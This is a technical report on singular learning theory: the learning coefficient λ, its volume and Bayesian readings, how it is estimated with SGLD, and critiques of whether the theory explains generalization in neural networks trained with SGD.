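# Whether singular learning theory still explains neural networks when its learning coefficient is read as geometry

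## The learning coefficient and the two ways to read it

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in statistical models with redundant parameters. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it with students and collaborators since about 2001. Neural networks have many redundant parameters, so the theory covers them where much of classical statistics does not. Its central number is the learning coefficient, written λ, which replaces the parameter count as a measure of a model's complexity. Researchers now estimate λ for real networks and track how it changes during training. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark of the sampling methods used to estimate λ, mentions language models with 100 million parameters.

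How one reads λ determines what these estimates can explain. Watanabe's theorems use λ to describe Bayesian learners, but λ can also be defined without a learner, as a property of a surface's shape. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference, so it matters which reading a claim relies on.

### Loss landscapes and redundant parameters

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does at a given setting of the parameters. If each possible setting is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there, the resulting terrain is called the loss landscape. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, moves the parameters downhill in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. The theory mostly concerns the population loss, the expected loss over the true data distribution,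 not the loss on one finite training set.

In a neural network, some steps away from a minimum leave the loss unchanged, whereas any step away from the bottom of an ordinary bowl raises it. The smallest example is a single neuron with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, which computes b·max(0, a·x) from an input x. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output the same for every x, so each setting lies on a curve of settings that compute the same function. If the right answer is always zero, the neuron is correct whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect settings form a cross made of the a and b axes. At the centre of the cross, changing either weight alone keeps the output at zero, but changing both at once does not.

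Degeneracy means that parameters can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the matrix version of the example above, in which a column of one weight matrix is zero, so the matching row of the matrix before it is free to vary. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who brought much of this theory to deep learning, discussed the rescaling of a and b with Filan in the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He finds that symmetry rather dull because it is present nearly everywhere. The interesting part is that different regions of the landscape, which hold different kinds of solution, are degenerate in different ways and to different degrees.

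Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how sharply the model's predictions respond to small parameter changes. A model that fails either condition is singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that feedforward networks built from neurons like the one above have a degenerate Fisher matrix at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Textbook results that assume regularity, such as the posterior settling into a bell curve around the true parameter, do not hold for these networks.

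### The definition by volume

How degenerate is a particular solution? One way to find out is to count the parameter settings near it that do almost as well.

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and draw a ball around it small enough that no point inside has lower loss. Pick a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and the question is how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a result of Watanabe's to answer it. For small ε,

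V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*, the multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. In the common case m = 1, the logarithm disappears and V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ. If w* is a global minimum and V(ε) is computed over the whole parameter space instead of the ball, the exponent is Watanabe's original learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

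Lau and colleagues illustrate the definition with two losses in two parameters. For L = w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The other loss, L = w₁²·w₂⁴, is zero along both axes. Within the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the region with loss below ε has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4.

At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the low-loss region of the degenerate surface has an area of 0.76, out of the square's total of 4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by the same factor, but shrinks the other region's area only roughly tenfold.

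These exponents also count bits. Specifying the low-loss region inside the ball takes −log₂ of the fraction of the ball that it fills. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the region's volume by 2^(−λ), which adds λ bits to the description, so a solution with a low λ takes few extra bits to specify more precisely. Each halving adds 1 bit at the bottom of the round bowl and a quarter of a bit on the degenerate surface.

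The neuron from earlier shows that the logarithm comes from the crossing point. If the correct output is always zero and the inputs are spread evenly around zero, the neuron's population loss is proportional to a²b². Levine calculates that the low-loss area near the crossing point is of order ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The two parameters together contribute only as much to λ as one ordinary parameter would.

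For simple landscapes, one can find λ by counting. If the loss near w* looks like a sum of d′ squares, λ is d′/2, so ten parameters of which only eight appear in the sum give λ = 4. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) adds the intermediate cases. An unused parameter contributes nothing, and one that enters as a fourth power contributes 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a square. This is why people often describe 2λ as an effective parameter count, though it need not be a whole number. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that most older measures of flatness use, cannot distinguish a fourth-power direction from a completely flat one.

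### Why a low λ does not mean a large basin

Hoogland and colleagues advise against reading "low λ" as "wide valley", and the mathematics supports them. The literature sometimes reads it that way. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), for example, calls the learning coefficient a measure of basin broadness.

Consider a loss c₁w₁² + c₂w₂² + c₃w₃² with positive coefficients. Large coefficients make a narrow, steep bowl and small ones make a broad, shallow bowl, but λ is 3/2 in every case. By the formula in Murfet and colleagues, the volume of the region where the loss is below ε is proportional to ε^(3/2) divided by the square root of c₁c₂c₃, so curvature changes the constant in front but not the exponent, which is λ.

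A basin with a lower λ can even be smaller at every practical tolerance. For example, L = w² has a coefficient of 1/2 and L = (100w)⁴ has a coefficient of 1/4, so the fourth-power loss is more degenerate. But at a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, its low-loss interval is ten times narrower than the other's. The two intervals are equally wide at ε = 10⁻⁸, and only below that is the more degenerate loss's interval wider. So λ gives the rate at which volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, but it doesn't by itself determine how much volume there was to begin with.

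A smooth change of coordinates in parameter space can change the volume of a region without changing the network's behaviour, which is a good reason to use the rate rather than the volume. Lau and colleagues prove that λ is invariant under any such local change of coordinates. The change can multiply V(ε) only by a factor between two fixed positive bounds, and such a factor cannot alter the exponent. Measures of flatness based on the Hessian lack this invariance.

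That invariance depends on λ being a limit, which a real network never reaches. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε instead. Their example is L = c²w² + w⁴ with c very small. At coarse tolerances the w⁴ term dominates and the measured exponent is about 1/4. At fine enough tolerances the quadratic term dominates and the exponent rises to 1/2. The change happens near ε = c⁴, where the two terms are equal in size (their paper misprints this as c^(1/4)). A measurement at ordinary precision would therefore give 1/4, although the true λ is 1/2.

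Bushnaq and colleagues trace the limit ε → 0 to the Bayesian theory. With unlimited data, a Bayesian learner's posterior lies entirely on settings of minimal loss, so only the loss landscape infinitely close to the minimum matters. The definition by volume inherits this limit, although it doesn't mention a posterior.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over parameter settings w, and reweights it as data arrive. For many standard loss functions, the loss Lₙ on n examples is an average negative log-probability, so the learner multiplies the prior weight of each setting w by exp(−n·Lₙ(w)). Normalizing the result gives the posterior. Before normalization, the total weight in a region around w* is the integral of φ(w)·exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) over that region. The region's free energy, F, is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region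 with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

Watanabe's formula describes F for large n. In the local form that Lau and colleagues give,

F ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n

with a remainder that stays bounded, in probability, as n grows. The term n·Lₙ(w*) is the cost of fitting badly and rises in proportion to the number of examples. The term λ·log n is the cost of complexity and rises far more slowly. The last term is the multiplicity correction, which vanishes when m = 1. In a regular model with d parameters λ equals d/2, and the first two terms become the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models that charges half a log n per parameter. Murfet and colleagues point out that this charge would rule out almost any large network, and that the mistake lies in applying a formula for regular models to a singular one.

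A rough argument shows why the λ in this formula equals the volume exponent. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n carry almost no weight, so the region's total weight is about exp(−n·Lₙ(w*)) times the volume V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n, plus a constant that contains c. Curvature therefore ends up in the bounded remainder. Because the tolerance ε is 1/n, the Bayesian limit n → ∞ corresponds to the geometric limit ε → 0.

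Watanabe's 2009 book proves this using Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a result in algebraic geometry that makes it possible to rewrite the loss near any degenerate point as a product of powers. The theorem requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the parameters and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to stay within a fixed multiple of its mean, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance. The local version also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. The variance condition holds when some setting of the network reproduces the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data.

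An invented example shows how the two main terms trade off. Region A has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, while region B has a lower loss, 0.49, but λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, A's free energy is about 569 and B's is about 697, so nearly all the posterior weight is on A. With 100,000 examples, the figures are about 50,115 and 49,345, and nearly all the weight is on B. The two free energies are equal near 20,000 examples, and the weight shifts abruptly around that point because it depends exponentially on free energy. In the Bayesian theory, this shift is a phase transition. Measured by λ, A is the simpler solution, so the posterior favors simplicity until there is enough data for B's lower loss to outweigh its higher λ.

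### The two readings

A Bayesian statistician does not need to choose between the two readings of the learning coefficient. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) describes learning coefficients both as algebraic invariants that quantify a model's geometric complexity and as the quantities that govern Bayesian marginal likelihoods. Both descriptions are correct, and the free energy formula translates results from one to the other. The choice between them matters only when the learner is not Bayesian.

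On the Bayesian reading, λ matters because of its role in theorems about the posterior. *Patterning* (2026) summarises the idea as Bayesian inference favouring simpler solutions, with simplicity measured by the LLC. Applying this to a trained network requires assuming that SGD resembles Bayesian updating closely enough for the theorem to carry over. On the geometric reading, λ describes the loss landscape around the parameters that training reached, and its value does not depend on how those parameters were found.

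The Bayesian reading assumes that results about Bayesian learning carry over to SGD, which nobody has proved. Levine states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. He lists connecting the two as an open problem, though he also cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Murfet told Filan that applying the Bayesian results to SGD has no rigorous justification so far, so researchers make predictions and test them by experiment. Lau and colleagues expect λ to be useful as a geometric measure outside the Bayesian setting, but say it is unknown whether its connection with generalization, a network's performance on new data, will hold there.

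The volume law and the invariance under changes of coordinates still hold if one drops the posterior as a model of training, since neither refers to a learner. It is less certain that training favours solutions with low λ, that it moves between solutions in sudden jumps, or that a lower λ means a smaller error on new data. Watanabe proved the last of these claims for Bayesian prediction, but for SGD each would need its own argument or experiment.

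### How researchers estimate λ

Measuring V(ε) directly is impractical in millions of dimensions, because randomly chosen points almost never land in the low-loss region. Lau and colleagues' method samples points near the trained network, favouring those with low loss, and records the average rise in loss.

The sampling distribution is a local Gibbs posterior. It gives each setting w a weight proportional to

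exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

The first part of the exponent penalizes high loss, with a strength that the inverse temperature β controls. The second part is a tether that keeps the samples near the trained parameters w*, and a larger γ makes it tighter. The LLC estimate is then

nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

A short calculation shows why this returns a volume exponent. Assume that V(ε) = c·ε^λ, and that the tether can be ignored. If each point is weighted by exp(−t·e), where e is its loss above the minimum, the weighted average of e is exactly λ/t. Multiplying by t, which here is nβ, gives λ. The constant c cancels, along with the curvature it contains. In a more degenerate landscape, the samples have more ways to move without increasing the loss, so the loss rises less and the estimate is lower.

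Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training. It starts at w*, and each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, with an added pull back towards w* and random noise scaled to the step size. Over many steps, the visited points approximate draws from the Gibbs posterior. For a language model of about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at each saved checkpoint.

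Several choices in this procedure are made for convenience. The default inverse temperature, β = 1/log n, comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which showed how to estimate λ without knowing the true distribution. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that other values are often more convenient because the sampler behaves better. By the calculation above, the samples typically sit λ/(nβ) above the minimum, so the choice of β also sets the tolerance at which one examines the landscape. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the tether can replace a sharp-edged ball under conditions on γ. Researchers also routinely run the estimator in the middle of training, although λ is defined only at a local minimum. Experiments are needed to determine how far the resulting numbers can be trusted.

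The method uses a prior, a posterior and a Bayesian sampler, but using it does not commit anyone to the view that training is Bayesian. The sampling begins after SGD has reached w*, and the estimate would be the same however SGD had got there. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) compares the estimator to older sharpness measures, which add random perturbations to a network's weights and record how much the loss increases. The Gibbs posterior replaces those random perturbations, which nobody supposes describe how the network learned. Lau and colleagues compare λ to a heat capacity, which is found by warming a material slightly and measuring the energy it absorbs. The same procedure also works on surfaces other than an ordinary loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to reinforcement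 learning, where a system learns from rewards, by sampling from a generalized posterior.

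## What the critics say is lost and what the defenders say is kept

Critics of the geometric reading mainly argue that Watanabe's theorems predict what a Bayesian learner does, so treating λ only as a property of the loss landscape gives up those predictions for networks trained with SGD. This critique has no standard statement, and its parts appear in forum posts, their replies and the caveats of research papers. Some of the people who wrote them use the learning coefficient in their own work.

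Much of the dispute is over whether a number like λ should provide a description, a prediction or a causal explanation. A description states a fact about a network or its loss landscape, such as "the LLC at this checkpoint is 50". A prediction is a claim about something not yet observed, and new observations can refute it. A causal explanation tells us why training produced one outcome and not another, so it also implies what would have happened without the cause. An LLC estimate might accurately describe the landscape around the point SGD reached, and even predict error on new data, although degeneracy had nothing to do with why SGD reached that point.

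### What the theorems predict and what they assume

The best-known prediction concerns error on new data. Suppose a learner sees n independent samples from a true distribution, and some setting of the model reproduces this distribution exactly. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. The Bayes generalization error is the extra log loss per example from predicting with this average instead of with the true distribution. As Levine states the theorem, the expected value of this error is λ/n, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n.

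With n = 10,000 examples and λ = 50, the theorem predicts an excess loss of 0.005 nats per example (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A regular model with 1,000 parameters has a coefficient of d/2 = 500, so its predicted excess loss is 0.05 nats, and it would need 100,000 examples to reach 0.005. A singular model with 1,000 parameters and λ = 50 generalizes like a regular model with 100 parameters. Both excess losses are measured above the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve.

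Engineers usually deploy one network, not an average over a posterior. The closest Bayesian counterpart is the Gibbs error, the expected error of a single setting drawn at random from the posterior. Aoyagi and Okada (2016), in *学習理論と学習係数* ("Learning theory and learning coefficients"), give its expected value as (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, which λ does not determine. In a regular model ν also equals d/2, so the Gibbs error is twice the Bayes error, or 0.1 nats in the example. For the singular model it is 0.005 + ν/10,000. A statistician can estimate ν from the training data, because ν/n is the expected gap between the Gibbs and Bayes errors on those data. Adding twice that gap to the Bayes training error gives an estimate of the Bayes generalization error without knowing the true distribution.

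The formulas in Aoyagi and Okada also cover a learner that raises the likelihood to a power β before forming its posterior. Ordinary Bayesian learning has β = 1. For other values, the expected Bayes error becomes

λ/(nβ) + (1 − 1/β)·ν/n

In a regular model the two coefficients are equal and β cancels, so the error is d/(2n) at every temperature. In a singular model they can differ, and then λ/n is correct only at β = 1. People who compare SGD to Bayesian learning often allow SGD its own temperature, so even if the comparison were exact, they could not simply reuse λ/n.

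The theory also predicts where the posterior concentrates. If two regions reach the same minimum loss but have coefficients λ₁ < λ₂, the free energy formula implies that the first has about n^(λ₂ − λ₁) times the posterior mass of the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. At n = 10,000, a difference of 1/2 gives a factor of 100 and a difference of 2 gives a factor of 100 million. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes this as concentration around the most singular part of the set of optimal parameters, where the asymptotic Bayes error is also smallest. When the losses differ, the same formula predicts the phase transitions described earlier.

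| Prediction | Approximate form | What the learner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalization error | excess loss of λ/n | average its predictions over the posterior, at β = 1 |
| Gibbs generalization error | excess loss of (λ + ν)/n | draw one setting from the posterior, at β = 1 |
| Concentration on low-λ regions | weight ratio of n^(λ₂ − λ₁) at equal loss | distribute weight according to the posterior |
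| Phase transitions | weight moves when two free energies cross | form a posterior at each n, with n already large enough for the formula at the crossing |

All four also need independent samples, a large n and the technical conditions from the previous section. Some of these are doubtful for neural networks even apart from SGD. Words in the same document are not independent. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that realistic networks never see enough data for the asymptotic formulas to hold. ReLU networks violate the condition that the likelihood be analytic, because the ReLU function, max(0, x), has a kink at zero. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) allows for piecewise-analytic models, which would cover most networks, but *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* calls for a separate theory where the activations are not analytic.

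### What is left without the posterior

The coefficient can still be defined when it is read as geometry. *The Loss Kernel* treats being singular as a purely geometric property and defines it before introducing any kind of learning. But the predictions in the table no longer follow, because each of them is about a posterior. SGD produces one setting of the parameters, and Watanabe's theorems don't restrict which one.

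A small example shows that λ/n can't be read as the error of an individual network. In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) study a model that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. In one case, the matrices have 26 entries in total and the target is a rank-one matrix. They calculate local learning coefficients at three settings of the matrices that fit the target perfectly, and get 7, 10.5 and 7. All three settings compute the same function, so they have the same error on any data. The difference between 7 and 10.5 is therefore a real difference between places in the landscape rather than a difference in how well the finished networks perform.

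The Bayesian posterior's concentration on degenerate regions does not carry over to gradient descent in a similarly simple case. The single neuron that should always output zero has loss a²b². If training follows the gradient downhill in infinitely small steps, a² and b² fall at the same rate, so a² − b² never changes. Training that starts at a = 2, b = 1 therefore ends at a = √3, b = 0, well away from the crossing point at a = b = 0, where the low-loss region is thickest. Training reaches the crossing only if a and b start equal in size, and more data would not change this. Real SGD adds noise, which might push the parameters along the valley towards more degenerate points, but the Bayesian theorems don't establish whether it does.

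The people who promote the theory mostly accept this. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organisation that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, shares Murfet's approach. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), he treats the Bayesian theory as a source of predictions to test on real networks, and he acknowledges that this leaves a gap. He says the theory "solves" (the quotation marks are his) generalization only for Bayesian learners and only on data from the training distribution. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam reached much the same view in a comment on Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), which denies that the theory explains generalization in neural networks at all. Forré finds the λ/n result very satisfying as an account of Bayesian learning. He adds that practitioners usually train with SGD and care about other things,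 such as error at finite sample sizes, and that Skalse could have stated this mismatch at the outset.

There is little disagreement about what Watanabe proved. The difficulty for the Bayesian reading comes when researchers test its predictions on networks trained with SGD. A failed prediction would count against the assumption that SGD resembles Bayesian learning, but not against the theorem, which never covered SGD. A successful prediction would be useful, but researchers would still need to explain why a theorem about posteriors led to a correct prediction about a process that doesn't sample from one.

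### Does the geometry add anything to counting?

Another objection, which would apply even if SGD did sample from a posterior, is that simpler arguments already explain why training should favour degenerate solutions. Erdil (2023) makes it in *My impression of singular learning theory*, on the forum LessWrong.

A computer stores parameters with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings, and many of them may compute the same function. If training visits settings with a probability that depends only on their loss, it reaches functions with the same loss in proportion to the number of settings that compute them. It would reach a function computed by a million settings a thousand times as often as one computed by a thousand. Erdil measures a function's complexity by how few settings compute it, and argues that functions with many settings are usually simple, since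 they use few of the available bits and leave the rest free to vary. The argument needs no singularities or algebraic geometry, and he asks, "what else does singular learning theory add here?"

One commenter under the post agrees that the idea of a bias towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s. The commenter says the new part is that volume gathers around singular points as the tolerance shrinks, but sees no obvious mechanism that would draw SGD to those points in particular. It is easier to see why SGD would end up in broad basins, but that idea doesn't belong to singular learning theory.

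Other replies defend the theory. The most specific uses the function θ₁θ₂x with a target of zero, which is the a²b² landscape again. Every point on the two axes computes the same function, so counting settings per function does not distinguish between them, whereas singular learning theory does because low-loss settings are more plentiful around the crossing. The commenter suggests this could matter if training stops early. If both parameters are still off by 0.1, the network computes 0.01x near the crossing but about 0.1x near the point (0, 1), which is ten times further from the target. Erdil replies that a coarser count gives the same result, since the product of two small enough numbers rounds to zero. He also asks why anyone needs to know which setting is likely if the aim is to understand generalization, which depends on the function.

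Low-loss parameters do crowd around the crossing, but less than both sides suggest. The coefficient λ is 1/2 at the crossing and everywhere else on the axes. Only the multiplicity differs, so the crossing gains only a factor of log n, not a power of n. In the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, a smaller square centered on the crossing with a tenth of the width covers 1% of the area. With 10,000 examples, and so a tolerance of about 1/10,000, the small square holds about 18% of the low-loss region. With 100 million examples, it holds about 55%.

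Erdil's argument weakens one claim for the theory, because a counting argument gives a reason to expect simple functions with much less mathematics. But his argument still relies on the assumption the critics object to, since it starts from the premise that SGD settles into a distribution in which a setting's probability falls exponentially with its loss. That distribution is a posterior with a temperature. A commenter points out that this premise requires the noise in SGD to be the same everywhere in the landscape, and a paper linked in the thread disputes that it is.

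Erdil also tested this premise, and it did badly. He calculates that if SGD matched a Bayesian update on the whole dataset, the learning rate should be of order 2NB/D, where N is the number of parameters, B the batch size and D the size of the dataset. For a language model with a billion parameters, 20 billion tokens of data and batches of a million tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of around 100,000, whereas engineers use rates far below 1. His estimate of the noise is rough, so this doesn't settle whether SGD resembles Bayesian learning, but he concludes that his picture leaves out something important.

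Counting is also hard to do in practice, an objection raised in another reply in the thread. The count depends on the details of floating-point arithmetic, and nobody can list all the settings of a large network. The learning coefficient describes nearly the same thing, and researchers can estimate it at a single trained network. The geometric reading has this advantage as much as the Bayesian one does.

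### What the defenders keep

Researchers who use λ have not given up the Bayesian theory, and *Patterning* still relies on it. The case for the geometric reading is therefore a fallback for what would remain if the comparison between SGD and Bayesian learning failed. It consists of three claims, and one can accept any of them without the others.

One claim is that a quantity can be worth measuring before a theory explains it. Hoogland's talk describes how engineers in the early nineteenth century built better steam engines using rules that related the pressure and temperature of gases, before thermodynamics and the kinetic theory explained those rules. Hoogland tells the story to argue that engineers eventually needed the deeper theory, particularly once boilers began to explode. But the history also supports the claim, because the gas laws were sound descriptions and gave good predictions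 decades before anyone could give the causal explanation.

Vaintrob, who has published work with the LLC estimator, applies the same idea to the existing experiments. He thinks highly of several, including one on how changes in the training data affect parts of a network and his own work with Nina Panickssery on networks that learn modular addition. But he does not consider them results of singular learning theory, because none of them depends on its approximation around a singularity. He prefers to call them "thermodynamic interpretations" of machine learning, and to use physicists' terms such as heat capacity for what they measure. He keeps the Bayesian posterior and rejects the singular asymptotics, so his position differs from the geometric reading, but on both views a measurement can remain useful without the theorem that inspired it.

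This only justifies the defenders in measuring the learning coefficient. A description is useful when it tracks something else that people care about, and experiments have to establish that for each use.

Defenders also claim that λ keeps its meaning in bits, and its invariance under changes of coordinates, without Bayes. Each halving of the loss tolerance takes λ more bits, so making the tolerance about 1,000 times finer, which is ten halvings, takes 500 bits when λ = 50 and 5,000 bits for the regular model with 1,000 parameters. Hoogland goes further and compares λ to the length of a program, the number of bits needed to specify the algorithm a network has learned. The two-matrix model is a reason for caution about this comparison, because its coefficients were 7 and 10.5 at settings that compute the same function. The bits specify a location in parameter space, so they measure an algorithm's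 complexity only to the extent that different algorithms leave different amounts of freedom around the settings that implement them.

λ also describes more than older measures do. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the rank of the Hessian, which counts the directions in which the loss curves upward quadratically, is at most 2λ at a local minimum. In the two-matrix model, one of the two settings with λ = 7 has a Hessian of rank 14, which equals 2λ. The other has rank 12, and the missing 2 comes from directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically. In trained networks the rank is hard to define, because the Hessian's eigenvalues fade gradually towards zero. Muta and Imaizumi compared estimates of 2λ with these eigenvalues in small networks. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, which their proof doesn't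 cover, the results did not clearly support the bound.

The remaining claim is the most ambitious: that links between λ and learning may have other sources than theorems about posteriors. Muta and Imaizumi provide the clearest example. They note that earlier theoretical support for the coefficient's role in generalization was limited to the Bayesian setting, and then prove a bound that holds for any method of training. Suppose that a learned setting lies within a small distance δ of a global minimum w₀ of the population loss. With high probability, its population loss exceeds its training loss by at most

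96·√(2λ(w₀)·L·B/n) + C·δ² + η

Here L, B and C are constants that depend on the network and the neighbourhood, and η is a chosen margin. A smaller η makes the guarantee less certain. The bound does not involve a posterior, so it applies directly to SGD, provided that SGD ends in the region the bound covers.

The bound shows that λ can be linked mathematically to generalization outside Bayesian theory, but the link is weak so far. With λ = 50, n = 10,000 and L and B both set to 1, the first term alone is 9.6. The loss in the neighbourhood can't exceed B, so a bound of 9.6 rules nothing out. The first term falls below 1 only at about 920,000 examples, whereas the Bayesian theorem predicts an excess of 0.005 at 10,000. The δ² term doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The bound also assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, and it doesn't explain why training would approach a minimum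 with a low λ.

The way λ enters the proof is also a problem. Muta and Imaizumi first derive a bound that depends on the rank of the Hessian, then replace the rank with 2λ. Because 2λ is at least as large as the rank, the original bound is equally tight or tighter. Their result therefore does not show that the extra information in λ, about directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic, is related to generalization.

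A causal explanation would need to include why SGD reaches degenerate solutions, and work on that question is at an early stage. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies a simplified SGD whose noise is equally strong in every direction, and relates its motion to the types of singularity in the loss on a fixed dataset. This is closer to practice than a theorem about a growing number of samples, although real SGD noise varies with direction and with position in parameter space.

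*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog post whose author disclaims any deep knowledge of the theory, sketches a different explanation that needs neither Bayesian inference nor exact singularities. The post argues that large networks never get close to a minimum during training, so results about an infinitely small neighbourhood of the minimum do not apply directly. But SGD's small batches add noise, whose strength depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Settings in a region whose losses differ by less than this noise are indistinguishable under SGD and act like a flat set. The network would then spend more of its time in regions with more such settings. The post offers no proof of this, but it does suggest a test: changing the learning rate or the batch size should change which directions count as flat, and therefore which solutions training tends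 to reach.

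## Whether the theory explained generalization in the first place

Watanabe's results about generalization no longer apply to trained networks when the learning coefficient is read as geometry. This is a serious loss only if those results explained why neural networks generalize. Skalse argued on 19 November 2023 that they did not, and Murfet, replying in the comments, agreed with him on the main point.

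Skalse's argument does not depend on the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. He thinks gradient descent is similar enough to sampling from a posterior that the difference is not a significant problem. If his argument is right, the theory would not explain generalization even in networks trained by exact Bayesian inference.

### The puzzle and the proposed answer

A network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits will usually classify new digits well. Skalse contrasts it with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points, which has about 450,000 spare degrees of freedom. He would expect the polynomial to predict new points badly. Redundant parameters don't explain the difference, because the same network can often fit the correct labels on the training images together with random labels on the test images. It can therefore express functions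 that match the training data and fail on the test images. Skalse concludes that networks must have an inductive bias towards simple functions, and that this bias is what needs explaining.

Polynomials differ less from networks than he suggests. A commenter pointed out that in many polynomial regression tasks, the error on new data falls again as one adds terms beyond the number needed for a perfect fit, an effect known as double descent. Polynomials can therefore also generalize with more parameters than data.

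Singular learning theory seemed to explain why neural networks generalize. The posterior concentrates where λ is low, and a low λ means few effective parameters. Few effective parameters mean a simple function, and simple functions generalize. Hoogland's earlier post, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, gave much the same argument as a chain of equivalences. Skalse rejects the step from few effective parameters to a simple function.

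Skalse argues that two things determine which functions a Bayesian learner prefers: its prior over the parameters and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so they don't determine which functions a particular learner will prefer. Skalse calls the λ/n theorem "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". In his view, it shows only that a learner does well relative to its built-in prior over functions, not that this prior suits real problems.

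Forré found this puzzling, because λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map. A different map generally gives a different λ, and Skalse's own example relies on that. Forré also compares λ favourably with the VC dimension, the classical measure of a model's capacity. The VC dimension depends only on which functions the model can express and gives worst-case guarantees, whereas λ also depends on the data and gives the average error.

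Forré is right that the theory takes the map into account, since λ can in principle be calculated from the map and the true distribution. But the general theorems don't establish which maps give a low λ on the problems people care about, and Skalse's objection depends only on that gap.

### Testing the polynomial example

Skalse illustrates the objection with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree four:

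f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The data are the single point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant 1 the simplest of them. He says that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the learner will therefore favour complicated functions.

The post first had the factors in the opposite order, with one parameter for the constant and five for x⁴. A commenter objected that the constant then had the most freedom, since changing any of the other 14 parameters would not affect it. Skalse agreed that the order was wrong and reversed it.

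λ doesn't favour x⁴ in either version. The calculation behind this claim is original to this report, not Skalse's. It treats each function in turn as the true one, with normally distributed noise and inputs spread over at least five values of x. The loss near a perfect setting then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. A coefficient whose correct value is not zero contributes 1/2 to λ, as an ordinary parameter does. A coefficient whose correct value is zero also contributes 1/2, however many factors it has, just as the two weights of the neuron with loss a²b² contributed 1/2 between them. λ is therefore 5/2 for every function the model can express.

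Counting directions one at a time overcounts the free ones here. When θ₁ = 1 and the other 14 parameters are zero, the model computes x⁴, and changing any one of those 14 alone has no effect. But changing θ₂ and θ₃ together changes the function, and at most ten of the 14 can vary freely at once. The settings that compute the constant 1 also form a ten-dimensional set.

Only the multiplicity m differs between the functions:

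| True function | λ | m, corrected model | m, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 11 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 8 |
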